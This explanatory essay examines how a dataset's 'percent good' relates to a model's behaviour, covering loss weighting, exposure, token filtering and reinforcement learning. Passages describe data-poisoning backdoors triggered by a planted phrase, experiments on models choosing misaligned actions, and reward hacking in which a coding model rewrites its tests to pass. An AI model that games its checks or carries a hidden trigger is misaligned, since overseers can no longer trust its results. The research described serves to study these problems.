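# What "percent good" means for a training dataset and for a model's behaviour

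## What does it mean to say that a dataset is 99 percent good?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a large body of text, called its training dataset. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People who build or study these systems often sum up a dataset's quality in a single figure, such as 99 percent good. "Good" may mean correct, harmless, honest or polite, depending on the speaker. The figure attracts attention mainly because people infer from it that a model trained on the dataset will behave well about 99 percent of the time. Both percentages are incomplete descriptions, and inferring the second from the first assumes a particular view of how training works.

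### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats with new probabilities. This is called sampling, and a chatbot produces its reply by sampling the tokens that follow the user's question.

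Training consists of many small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, which together lower a measure of error, the loss. The standard loss for language models is cross-entropy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of the training text, meaning how often each possible text appears in it, and p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to the text x. The loss is an average over the training text. It is near zero where the model gave high probability to what the text contains, and large where the model gave it almost none. The formula does not depend on whether x is true, kind or safe.

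Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. This produces a base model, which continues any text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often questions paired with suitable answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. "The dataset" may mean the pretraining text or the fine-tuning set, which can differ greatly in size and quality.

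### The proportional claim

The proportional claim is that a dataset that is x percent good produces a model that behaves well about x percent of the time. Roger Dearnaley (2025) makes this claim in *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dearnaley expects a sufficiently capable model trained on data that is 99 percent good and 1 percent bad to behave well about 99 percent of the time, at least on inputs like those in the training data, because "the distribution you train on is the distribution you get". Dearnaley's earlier *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024) describes the limiting case in a thought experiment where a helpful answer follows every sincere question in the training text. Dearnaley argues that the model would then learn that an answer always follows a question, and nobody would need to fine-tune it to answer.

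Dearnaley argues partly by contrast with reinforcement learning, where training can exploit any flaw in the scoring, so a small flaw may grow into a large one. Training a model to predict data does not push the model to exploit flaws in this way, so 1 percent of bad data should stay roughly a 1 percent problem.

A little arithmetic shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose that one question occurs many times in the training data, and that a good answer follows it 99 times in 100 and a bad answer the remaining time. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the good answer. Its average loss on this question is

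−0.99 log q − 0.01 log(1 − q)

and this is lowest when q is exactly 0.99. With natural logarithms the loss there is about 0.056. A worse model, with q at 0.9, has a loss of 0.127. But a better-behaved model, with q at 0.999, also has a higher loss, about 0.070. Training on this data pushes the model towards 99 percent from both sides. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a measure of coverage for this reason: to reach a low loss, a model has to spread its probability over as much of the reference text as possible, and in this case that includes the bad answers.

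So the proportional claim has a real mechanism behind it, and Kalai and colleagues describe pretraining in much the same terms, as an attempt to approximate the distribution of the training text. They also show that a perfect match would take a prohibitively large dataset, and that a well-trained base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The proportional claim therefore fails even when the dataset is 100 percent good, because the model still gives some wrong answers.

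Replies also differ from the training text because training scores the model one token at a time on text somebody else wrote, while a reply may run to hundreds of the model's own tokens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* cites earlier work in which the randomness of the model's choices matched the loss early in a text, then rose as the text grew longer. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) proves a bound showing that, in the worst case, even a small cross-entropy gives little control over what the model generates.

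The operator of a chatbot can also change how it samples tokens. Course slides from the University of Washington, *Large Language Models*, describe a setting called temperature, which makes sampling more or less random, and a greedy method, which always takes the most probable token. Suppose that a single token decides between the good and bad answers to the question from the arithmetic above. With the same data and the same model, the answer is good 99 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 99.99 percent at 0.5, and 100 percent with the greedy method.

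Dearnaley allows for some of this. The post excludes the effects of prompting and notes that training can narrow a model's output towards whatever is most common. This might raise good behaviour above 99 percent, just as language models spell better than much of the text they learn from. A reader who replied to the post thought these allowances were too small. The reader argued that the output matches the training distribution only if nobody has tampered with the data and nobody prompts the model, and that a prompt setting the model up as a chatbot already takes it a long way from most of its training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supports the reader's point about tampering. It found that an attack's success depended on the number of planted bad examples rather than their percentage. Dearnaley accepted that the match is only approximate,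 and replied that people who want predictable behaviour should avoid prompts unlike anything in the training data.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes training in a way that would undercut the claim more deeply. It proposes that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. The paper cites experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. When the user's request in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the same code did not produce this broad bad behaviour. If this view is right, bad examples can affect the model's behaviour everywhere through what they imply about the character, rather than only leading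 it to reproduce bad replies in the same proportion.

The intuition is probably fairly reliable for a base model that is sampled at a temperature of 1 and continues familiar kinds of text. It is less reliable for a finished chatbot, which has usually been fine-tuned and trained with reinforcement learning, and which answers whatever its users ask.

### The formula and the choices inside it

All of this takes the two percentages for granted. Yet any figure for "percent good", whether for data or for behaviour, comes from the same calculation, a weighted average:

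percent good = 100 × (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here n is the number of items, and gᵢ is the goodness of item i, usually 1 for good and 0 for bad, though a judge may give a value in between. The weight wᵢ is how much item i contributes to the total. If every weight is 1, the formula is the number of good items divided by the number of items. Somebody has to make four choices to use the formula, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone what those choices were.

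- The unit is the thing that counts as one item: a token, a reply, a conversation, a task or a user. If one reply in a conversation of ten is bad, then 90 percent of its replies are good, but a strict judge will count the whole conversation as bad.
- The judge is the person, rule or model that assigns the goodness values. A doctor and a keyword filter may disagree about the same answer on drug doses.
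- The weight may be equal for every unit, or it may follow length, frequency or possible harm, and other weights give other percentages.
- The mix is the proportion of each kind of case, or slice, among the items.

A dataset has a definite composition, so its mix can look like a fact instead of a choice, but a model has no such composition. It replies only to prompts, so any figure for its behaviour has to assume some distribution of prompts. Kalai and colleagues define a model's error rate as the sum, over all pairs of a prompt c and an erroneous reply r, of μ(c) × p̂(r | c), where μ(c) is the probability that prompt c comes up and p̂(r | c) is the probability that the model then gives reply r. The error rate therefore depends on μ as well as on the model.

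*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Jian Ouyang, Arman T and Ge Jin, 2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, in which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the examples were correct. Each example counted equally towards the data percentage. Three experts labelled the examples, with an agreement score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement, though the paper also says, in discussing the study's limits, that it relied on correctness labels from OpenAI. The behaviour percentage was based on the model's answers to 100 machine-generated test questions in each field, which an AI model judged. Plotting the behaviour percentage against the data percentage therefore compares experts' judgements of one set of answers with an AI model's judgements of another. The comparison can still be informative, but a point where the two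 percentages happen to be equal has no special meaning.

### An invented dataset

A hypothetical fine-tuning set of 10,000 conversations, each with one question and one reply, shows the difference between the ways of counting. A judge has marked each conversation good or bad based on its reply, and we assume for now that every mark is correct. The conversations fall into three slices.

| Slice | Conversations | Good | Bad | Percent bad |
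|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 9,000 | 8,982 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Coding | 900 | 864 | 36 | 4 |
| Medication | 100 | 54 | 46 | 46 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 1 |

Good replies average 200 tokens and bad replies average 1,000.

The per-example share is the number of good examples divided by the total number of examples, with each counted once. Here 9,900 of the 10,000 conversations are good, so the share is 99 percent. Averaging the slices' percentages, weighted by size, gives the same figure: 0.90 × 99.8 + 0.09 × 96 + 0.01 × 54 = 99. Everyday questions have nine tenths of the weight in that average. Only 54 percent of the medication replies are good, but that slice is so small that even if all 100 of its replies were bad, the overall figure would fall only to 98.46 percent.

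### Ill-posed claims and misleading ones

A claim about this dataset can go wrong in two ways that need different fixes. The first is that it can be ill-posed, meaning that it has no definite truth value until somebody supplies a missing choice. "This dataset is 99 percent good" is ill-posed because the weighting is missing. Suppose two analysts have read all 10,000 conversations and agree on every label, but one counts each conversation once and the other gives long replies more weight than short ones. They will arrive at different percentages, and since inspecting the data further can't settle which of them is right, they need to agree on a weighting.

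The sentence "99 percent of the conversations, each counted once, are good" is precise and, given the judge's marks, true, but it can still mislead. A pharmacy that wants a model to answer customers' questions about medicines may read it and expect one in a hundred of the conversations that matter to it to be bad, when the actual number is 46 in a hundred. The pharmacy needs a second figure, for the medication slice, rather than a more precise statement of the 99 percent.

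The first diagnosis can seem pedantic when applied to data. Most people who hear "99 percent of the data" will think of examples counted once, which is often reasonable, and the claim is definite enough where everyone in a conversation shares that convention. The other half of the proportional claim, "the model behaves well 99 percent of the time", is less definite. It sounds like a plain frequency, but there is no customary set of prompts for a listener to assume. The prompts could as naturally be a developer's test questions, last month's traffic or questions from a pharmacy's customers.

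Once both halves of the proportional claim are defined, it can be false even on its own reasoning. Suppose a model copied the invented dataset perfectly, slice by slice, as intuition suggests it should. If "99 percent good" counts each conversation once and "behaves well" refers to questions about medication, the model would give good replies to those questions 54 percent of the time.

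## Does the percentage change if tokens are counted instead of examples?

The invented dataset is 99 percent good when each conversation counts once. Its per-token share, good tokens divided by all tokens, is different and depends on how much of each bad reply the judge marks as bad. The 9,900 good replies average 200 tokens, for a total of 1,980,000, and the 100 bad replies average 1,000 tokens, for a total of 100,000. If every token of a bad reply is bad, then 100,000 of the 2,080,000 reply tokens are bad, and the dataset is 95.2 percent good by token.

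If each bad reply instead contains a single bad passage of 20 tokens, such as a sentence giving the wrong dose, and its other 980 tokens are good, then only 2,000 tokens are bad and the same data are 99.9 percent good. The gaps are wider in the medication slice, assuming that replies there have the same average lengths.

| Way of counting | Whole dataset, percent good | Medication slice, percent good |
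|---|---|---|
| Each conversation once | 99 | 54 |
| Tokens, every token of a bad reply bad | 95.2 | 19.0 |
| Tokens, only a 20-token passage bad | 99.9 | 98.4 |

When bad replies are bad throughout, length alone explains the difference. If b is the fraction of examples that are bad, and bad replies are r times as long as good ones on average, the fraction of bad tokens is

br / (1 − b + br)

This equals b only when r is 1. Here r is 5, so the 1 percent of examples that are bad contain 4.8 percent of the tokens. If the bad replies were 40 tokens long, r would be 0.2 and only 0.2 percent of the tokens would be bad.

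Real datasets show the same spread. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, mixed Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter into about 4 billion tokens of training text. The documents held about 212 million tokens, or 5.3 percent of the total. But when a classifier scored them sentence by sentence, 97 million of those tokens were in sentences it rated not toxic, and only 34 million in sentences it rated definitely toxic. So 5.3 percent of the text is toxic if we count whole documents, but 0.85 percent if we count only the sentences rated definitely toxic.

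The right count depends on what the percentage is for. Anyone asking how often the training data demonstrate an unsafe answer should count replies, because the 980 sound tokens around a wrong dose don't help a customer who acts on it. A developer who plans to delete the bad replies, and wants to know how much text that would remove, should count all their tokens, which gives 4.8 percent. If the developer can cut only the bad passages, that would remove 0.1 percent. Marking every token as bad also makes sense for a reply that is bad from beginning to end, such as a stream of abuse.

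### Averaging the loss over tokens or over examples

Whoever writes the training code has to make a similar choice. A training program works through the data in batches, and it averages the loss over each batch before adjusting the model. Suppose a batch has n examples, example i has Tᵢ tokens, and Sᵢ is the sum of the losses on those tokens. The program can average over all the tokens at once:

token-averaged loss = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

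Or it can average within each example first, and then across examples:

example-averaged loss = (S₁/T₁ + S₂/T₂ + … + Sₙ/Tₙ) / n

*ARLArena* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, describes these as the two most common choices in practice.

A batch might contain a good reply of 200 tokens and a bad one of 1,000 from the invented dataset. If the model's loss averages 1 per token on the good reply and 2 per token on the bad one, the token-averaged loss is (200 + 2,000) / 1,200, or about 1.83, and the example-averaged loss is (1 + 2) / 2, or 1.5. The bad reply has five sixths of the weight in the token average because it has five sixths of the tokens. It has half the weight in the example average, where each of its tokens counts a fifth as much as a token in the good reply.

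In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate both replies, so averaging the loss over tokens instead of examples gives the long bad reply more weight. If the whole dataset were a single batch, the weight on bad replies would match their percentage of the data, which is 4.8 percent counted by tokens and 1 percent counted by examples. The difference shrinks with small batches, because each batch's loss is divided by that batch's own token total, and disappears with one example per batch.

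This detail has caused errors in widely used software. Programs often split a batch into chunks that fit in memory and then combine the results. Hugging Face, which maintains a popular library for training models, used to average within each chunk. *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* describes how it switched to a sum divided by the number of tokens in all the chunks. Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization* gives the example of two processors, one handling 900 tokens and the other 100. If each takes its own average and the program then averages the two, a token in the smaller group counts nine times as much as one in the larger. The training service Fireworks AI lets customers choose the method and divides by tokens by default. Two developers could therefore train on the same labelled data and give the bad replies different weights without knowing it.

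### What reinforcement learning papers changed

Researchers have examined this averaging most closely in reinforcement learning, where long replies are common. A popular method called GRPO has the model write several replies to each question, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. Training then makes the tokens of above-average replies more likely and those of below-average replies less likely. Every token in a reply is assigned the same value, based on how the reply's score compares with the average. The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each reply before averaging across replies.

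Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that dividing by the reply's length biases training. Suppose two wrong replies have the same score, but one has 200 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token of the longer reply is penalised a fifth as much, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones, because each of their tokens is rewarded more. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of an older method, PPO, whose mathematical definition doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. In their experiments on mathematics problems, it made wrong answers substantially shorter while maintaining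 accuracy.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports a similar problem and switches to the token average. The example average gave too little penalty to very long replies full of gibberish and repetition, and the model learned too little from good long ones. Adding the token average raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, only from 41 to 42 percent, while all of the paper's changes together raised it from 30 to 50. *DAPO* credits the token average mainly with steadier training and healthier growth in the length of replies.

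The token average is also biased. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation* that if wrong replies are longer on average than right ones, the penalties for wrong replies carry more weight in the update than the rewards for right ones. In their tests, neither average was always better. At its best point in training, the token average was about 1.3 percentage points ahead for one combination of model and dataset and 0.7 points behind for another. They propose averaging over tokens separately for right and wrong replies, then weighting each result by the number of replies in that group.

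It is also unclear which average makes replies longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes two runs that differ only in the line of code that sets the average. One drifts towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones. *DAPO* attributes unhealthy growth in length to the example average, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports longer replies with the token average, which were not necessarily more accurate. It compared whole methods that also differ in other ways, so I would not put much weight on that result. Which average makes replies longer probably depends on whether the long replies in a batch are mostly right or mostly wrong.

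### Some tokens matter more than others

Even if every token has the same weight in the loss, the model learns much more from some than from others. Training on a token that the model already predicts confidently changes little. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that when a model was fine-tuned on long worked solutions, a small group of high-loss tokens supplied most of the learning signal. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where the most important tokens were the minority at which the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain.

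When a model is asked for something harmful, the first few tokens of its reply can largely determine whether the hundreds that follow are harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with versions that their developers had trained to be safe. On 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, the two versions' token probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens of the answers than later on. The researchers also started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Without further training, this reduced Llama's rate of harmful replies from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent, and Gemma's from 85.4 percent to 1.0 percent.

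Later work suggests that this shallowness came from how developers trained models at the time. Qi and colleagues extended the effect deeper into the reply by training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, also extended it by ordering the training examples from easy to hard. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports a large effect that persists throughout the reply.

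Most of the correction may still be needed in the early tokens. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model with a copy of itself that had safety instructions, using the model's own replies to 500 harmful requests. The two differed most within the first 10 tokens, and on openers such as "Sure" and "Here". Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token in the reply equal weight in the loss, and Fu and colleagues argue that this dilutes the signal from the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies.

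A per-token percentage gives every token the same weight, whether it is a comma or a word that shapes the whole reply. In a bad reply of 1,000 tokens, an opening "Sure" is only 0.1 percent of the text, but it may strongly influence the rest. If the reply is bad because it gives a wrong dose, the decisive token is more likely to be a number in the middle.

### Filtering by token

If the bad material in a document is short, removing the whole document wastes good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether removing only the bad tokens works better. They wanted models that lacked medical knowledge but kept related knowledge such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that models of this size are too weak to show.

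They first labelled tokens in a sample of 128,000 documents, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and the label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a small classifier, which they ran over FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web text. They then pretrained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on the text, filtered in one of two ways. Loss masking kept the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, while removal replaced them with a placeholder. For comparison, they trained other models on text with whole documents removed.

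For the 521-million-parameter models, the share of tokens filtered out ranged from 3 to 50 percent. Filtering by token worsened the models' predictions of medical text as much as filtering by document did, but worsened their predictions of biology text less. The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text needed less than 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the token-removal model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine.

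Models can learn from fragments of documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short phrases inside English documents, although a count of documents would have put the French at close to zero. Filtering out most of the unwanted documents therefore may not remove most of their effect. *DETER* (2026), which compares its own method with token filtering, notes that a document filter tuned for the best balance of errors would leave 15 percent of medical documents in place, and that predictions of medical text improve quickly when even a few get through. Token filters also need accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even small increases in the error rate made the filtering noticeably worse.

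### Can a single token be good or bad?

Each occurrence of a token can be labelled good or bad in its context, but a fixed list of bad tokens won't work because the same token can be good in one place and bad in another. For example, "500" is correct in one sentence about a drug and dangerous in another. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which may belong to medicine or to computer security. Training also works on occurrences, since the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The judge may also need to read what comes after, because a wrong dose is harmless if the next sentence warns against it. Rathi and Radford's classifier reads the text in both directions for this reason.

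A harder problem is that the model both learns to predict each token and reads it as context for later tokens. An insult may be bad for the model to produce but useful for it to recognise. Wang and colleagues separated these two roles by leaving toxic tokens in the text but removing them from the loss. Their model recognised toxic text better than one trained normally on the same documents, and produced significantly less of it. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) masks unhelpful tokens in fine-tuning data in the same way. If we masked the 20-token passages in the invented dataset, the text the model reads would still be 99.9 percent good, but the tokens it learns to produce would be 100 percent good.

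The objection is strongest when a reply is bad because it leaves something out. Suppose a reply about a medication gives the correct dose but doesn't warn that the drug is dangerous with alcohol. Everything it says is accurate, and cutting any part wouldn't improve it. If all 100 bad replies in the invented dataset were like this, a judge looking for bad tokens would find none and report 100 percent good, while a judge reading whole replies would report 99 percent.

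## Does an example's share of the dataset equal its share of the training?

The per-example and per-token shares both describe the files a developer has collected, but training may not use every file equally often. Developers draw more heavily on sources they trust, go through small datasets several times, and include duplicates by accident. So 1 percent of the files can make up much more or much less than 1 percent of what the model is trained on.

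### Exposure

An example's exposure is the number of times that the model trains on it:

exposure = copies × sampling weight × passes

"Copies" is the number of times the example appears in the files. Each source of examples, such as a website or a slice of the dataset, has a sampling weight. Relative to its size, a source with a weight of 2 is sampled twice as often as one with a weight of 1. A pass, or epoch, is one trip through the whole weighted collection.

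In the invented dataset of 10,000 conversations, 100 are about medication. Suppose the developer gives those 100 a weight of 11, leaves the rest at 1, and trains for three passes. Each medication conversation then has an exposure of 33, and each of the other 9,900 has an exposure of 3. The total is 3,300 + 29,700 = 33,000, so 1 percent of the conversations make up 10 percent of what the model sees. (A weight of 10 would give only 9.2 percent, because the extra draws also add to the total.) The number of passes doesn't affect this percentage, since it multiplies every exposure equally.

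Weighting each conversation by its exposure gives a frequency-weighted share, the percentage good when each kind of case counts as often as it occurs. The 46 bad medication replies now account for 1,518 exposures and the other 54 bad replies for 162, which together make 5.1 percent of the total. The dataset is therefore 99 percent good by file but 94.9 percent good by exposure. Within the medication slice, 54 percent of exposures are still good, because the weight applies to good and bad replies alike. A model that copied its training data perfectly would answer medication questions no better or worse than before. Duplicating good and bad replies unevenly would change the share within the slice. If a copying error doubled only the 46 bad medication replies, the good share would fall to 37 percent.

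Published mixtures show similar gaps. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then ran a 50-billion-token stage called midtraining. Midtraining used 25 billion tokens of long web documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality collection and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. The questions were 2 percent of midtraining but 0.18 percent of the whole run. For another version, the researchers removed the 9.3 percent of the pretraining text that a filter had flagged as discussing AI. This left 453.5 billion distinct tokens, and they drew from these again to reach 500 billion, so the model trained on some documents more than once.

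### What repetition does

Seeing one example ten times doesn't teach a model the same amount as seeing ten examples once each, so we need to know more than an example's share of the exposure. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), for which they trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90 percent of the tokens were new text and the other 10 percent came from repeating a small sample. The sample's size varied between runs, for example 1 percent of the total repeated 10 times or 0.1 percent repeated 100 times, but it always made up 10 percent of the exposure.

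The damage depended on how many times the sample was repeated. For a model with 800 million parameters, it peaked at about 100 repeats, where the model predicted new text only about as well as one half its size. Far fewer or far more repeats did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the middle range the model can just about memorise the sample, and that doing so uses up much of its capacity. Some abilities suffered more than others. With 3 percent repeated data at the worst number of repeats, models performed like ones at most 15 percent smaller at general prediction, but like ones as small as a third of their size at continuing a repeated paragraph.

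More recent work covers the case where a developer repeats the whole dataset because there is no more text to use. An earlier formula by Muennighoff and colleagues, from 2023, lets the value of each repeat decay towards zero, so that extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and found that extra passes do become harmful. Their simplest formula is

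loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Here N is the number of parameters, U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated from their results. The first three terms represent the unpredictability of language itself, the effect of a model that is too small, and the effect of too little data. Repeated tokens count as much as new ones in the third term. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, which means learning the particular training text rather than text in general. It doubles if the model is twice as large or if there is half as much distinct text. In a more detailed version that fits better, the penalty also grows faster than the number of repeats.

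The researchers tested the new formula's predictions with 250 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computing power. Under a standard formula that treats repeats as new text, the predicted best choice was a model with 280 million parameters trained for 12 passes. Under the detailed version of the new formula, it was a model with 700 million parameters trained for 5 passes, and this model predicted text better. Lovelace and colleagues also found that much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's internal numbers small, reduced the penalty for repetition by about 70 percent, so the harm from repeating data depends partly on settings unrelated to the data.

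Both groups measured how well models predict text, so their results don't show how much worse a model behaves after seeing a bad reply 33 times instead of 3. The model is unlikely to behave eleven times worse. It may memorise the reply and repeat it when asked the same question, while its answers to similar questions change much less.

### When the examples arrive

Exposure also doesn't measure when in training a model sees an example. In their main experiment, Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI affects how an AI model behaves by varying that text and keeping the rest of the training the same. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation, such as designing a successor system, and offers an aligned action (one that respects the developers' intentions) and a misaligned one. They then used other models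 to write documents, including news articles, stories and research papers, in which an AI faces a similar situation and makes the aligned choice. They added 5 billion tokens of these documents to the 500 billion of pretraining and 500 million to the 50 billion of midtraining, so the documents made up about 1 percent of all training tokens.

Adding 1 percent of text about well-behaved AI lowered the rate at which the base model chose the misaligned action from 45 percent to 9 percent on questions whose situations also appeared in the added documents. On questions that the researchers had held back, the rate fell from 40 percent to 6 percent, so the model wasn't only recalling particular scenarios. Removing the 9.3 percent of text that discussed AI had a smaller effect, lowering the rate on the first set of questions only to 31 percent. But adding the same quantity of documents about misaligned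 AI raised that rate only to 51 percent, and left the rate on the held-back questions at 40 percent.

The experiment shows that a document's share of all tokens is a poor guide to its effect, since equal shares of the two kinds of document had very different effects. But the change of 36 percentage points from 1 percent of the tokens does not directly refute the proportional claim. Most web text has no bearing on what an AI would do when it designs its successor, and the researchers generated about 2,800 documents for each question in the first group, so these documents probably made up most of the relevant text. The questions also force a choice between two options, and the researchers trained only one model for each condition.

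Tice and colleagues then trained some models on the documents only in midtraining, and others only in a final stage that made up the last 1 percent of base training. Each of these models received about 500 million tokens of the documents, 0.09 percent of the total and less than a tenth of the original quantity. The late documents still changed the base model's choices more than the larger quantity spread throughout training. Further training as a chatbot removed this advantage. The model trained on the documents throughout then chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time, against 15.2 percent for the model trained on them only in the final stage.

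By contrast, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends including specialised subject matter as early in training as possible. It reports that developers who rely on fine-tuning alone need a larger model to get the same performance in the specialised field. The two findings are compatible if knowledge of a field builds up slowly while a tendency to choose one kind of action can shift quickly, though neither study tested this.

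### Is share the right quantity?

For some kinds of bad data, a share may be the wrong thing to measure, even after adjusting for weighting, repetition and timing. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change what a model does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared, and behave normally otherwise. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more text, as is usual, so a fixed number of planted documents was a smaller share of it.

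The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked about equally well at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest, a drop by a factor of about 22. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In some tests, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

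It doesn't follow that 250 wrong answers about drug doses would ruin a model of any size, because correct answers can dilute them. The trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, and gibberish follows it every time. The text containing the trigger is therefore 100 percent bad, however much clean text is added, because clean text never contains the phrase. But if some documents give the wrong dose of a common drug, others give the right one, and adding more of those lowers the wrong answer's share of the text on that subject. Ordinary errors also tend to differ from one another, whereas an attacker can make every planted document teach the same thing.

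Seen this way, the result fits the proportional claim better than it first appears to, because the model does what the data show both in the slice with the trigger and everywhere else. But the claim can't explain why 250 documents were enough when 100 were not, since the slice is entirely bad in both cases. I think the number of examples determines whether the model learns to treat a slice separately, and the share of good examples within the slice determines what it learns to do there. For a rare subject with few examples, such as the 100 medication conversations, both the number and the share are worth reporting.

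### Reinforcement learning changes the share as it goes

In pretraining and fine-tuning, the developer's choices determine in advance how often the model trains on each example, even if nobody calculates the number. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring replies, and the model trains on replies it generates itself. The bad share of the training material depends on what the model currently produces, so it changes as the model learns.

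Suppose a coding model cheats in 1 percent of its replies, for instance by rewriting the tests its code has to pass, and the scoring program doesn't detect this. The odds of cheating are the probability of cheating divided by the probability of not cheating, here 1 to 99. If the reward doubles these odds at each update, they are 2ⁿ to 99 after n updates. Cheating passes 50 percent of replies at the seventh update, when the odds reach 128 to 99.

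| Updates | Percent cheating, from 1 percent | Percent cheating, from 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 39.3 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 56.4 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 50.6 |

Making the cheat ten times rarer at the start delays the halfway point by only three updates. The percentage of cheats keeps rising as long as cheats outscore honest replies, whereas training on a fixed dataset pulls the model towards the percentage in the data.

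*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes an experiment that measured this. The company asked a model with 1 billion parameters for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56 percent of stories at the start and took 18 updates to reach half of them. "Forgotten" started at 7.81 percent and took 11 updates. Above a starting rate of about 1 percent, each doubling of that rate saved three to five updates, as we would expect if the odds of using the word doubled every three to five updates.

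Rarer words took much longer than this rule predicts. "Copper", which started at 0.31 percent, needed 45 updates, and "Tuesday", which started at 0.16 percent, had reached only 47.7 percent after 100. Reward can strengthen only what the model produces. With 128 replies per update, a word that appears in 0.16 percent of replies is missing from about four updates in five. The lowest starting rates are also very uncertain. All the starting rates are multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story.

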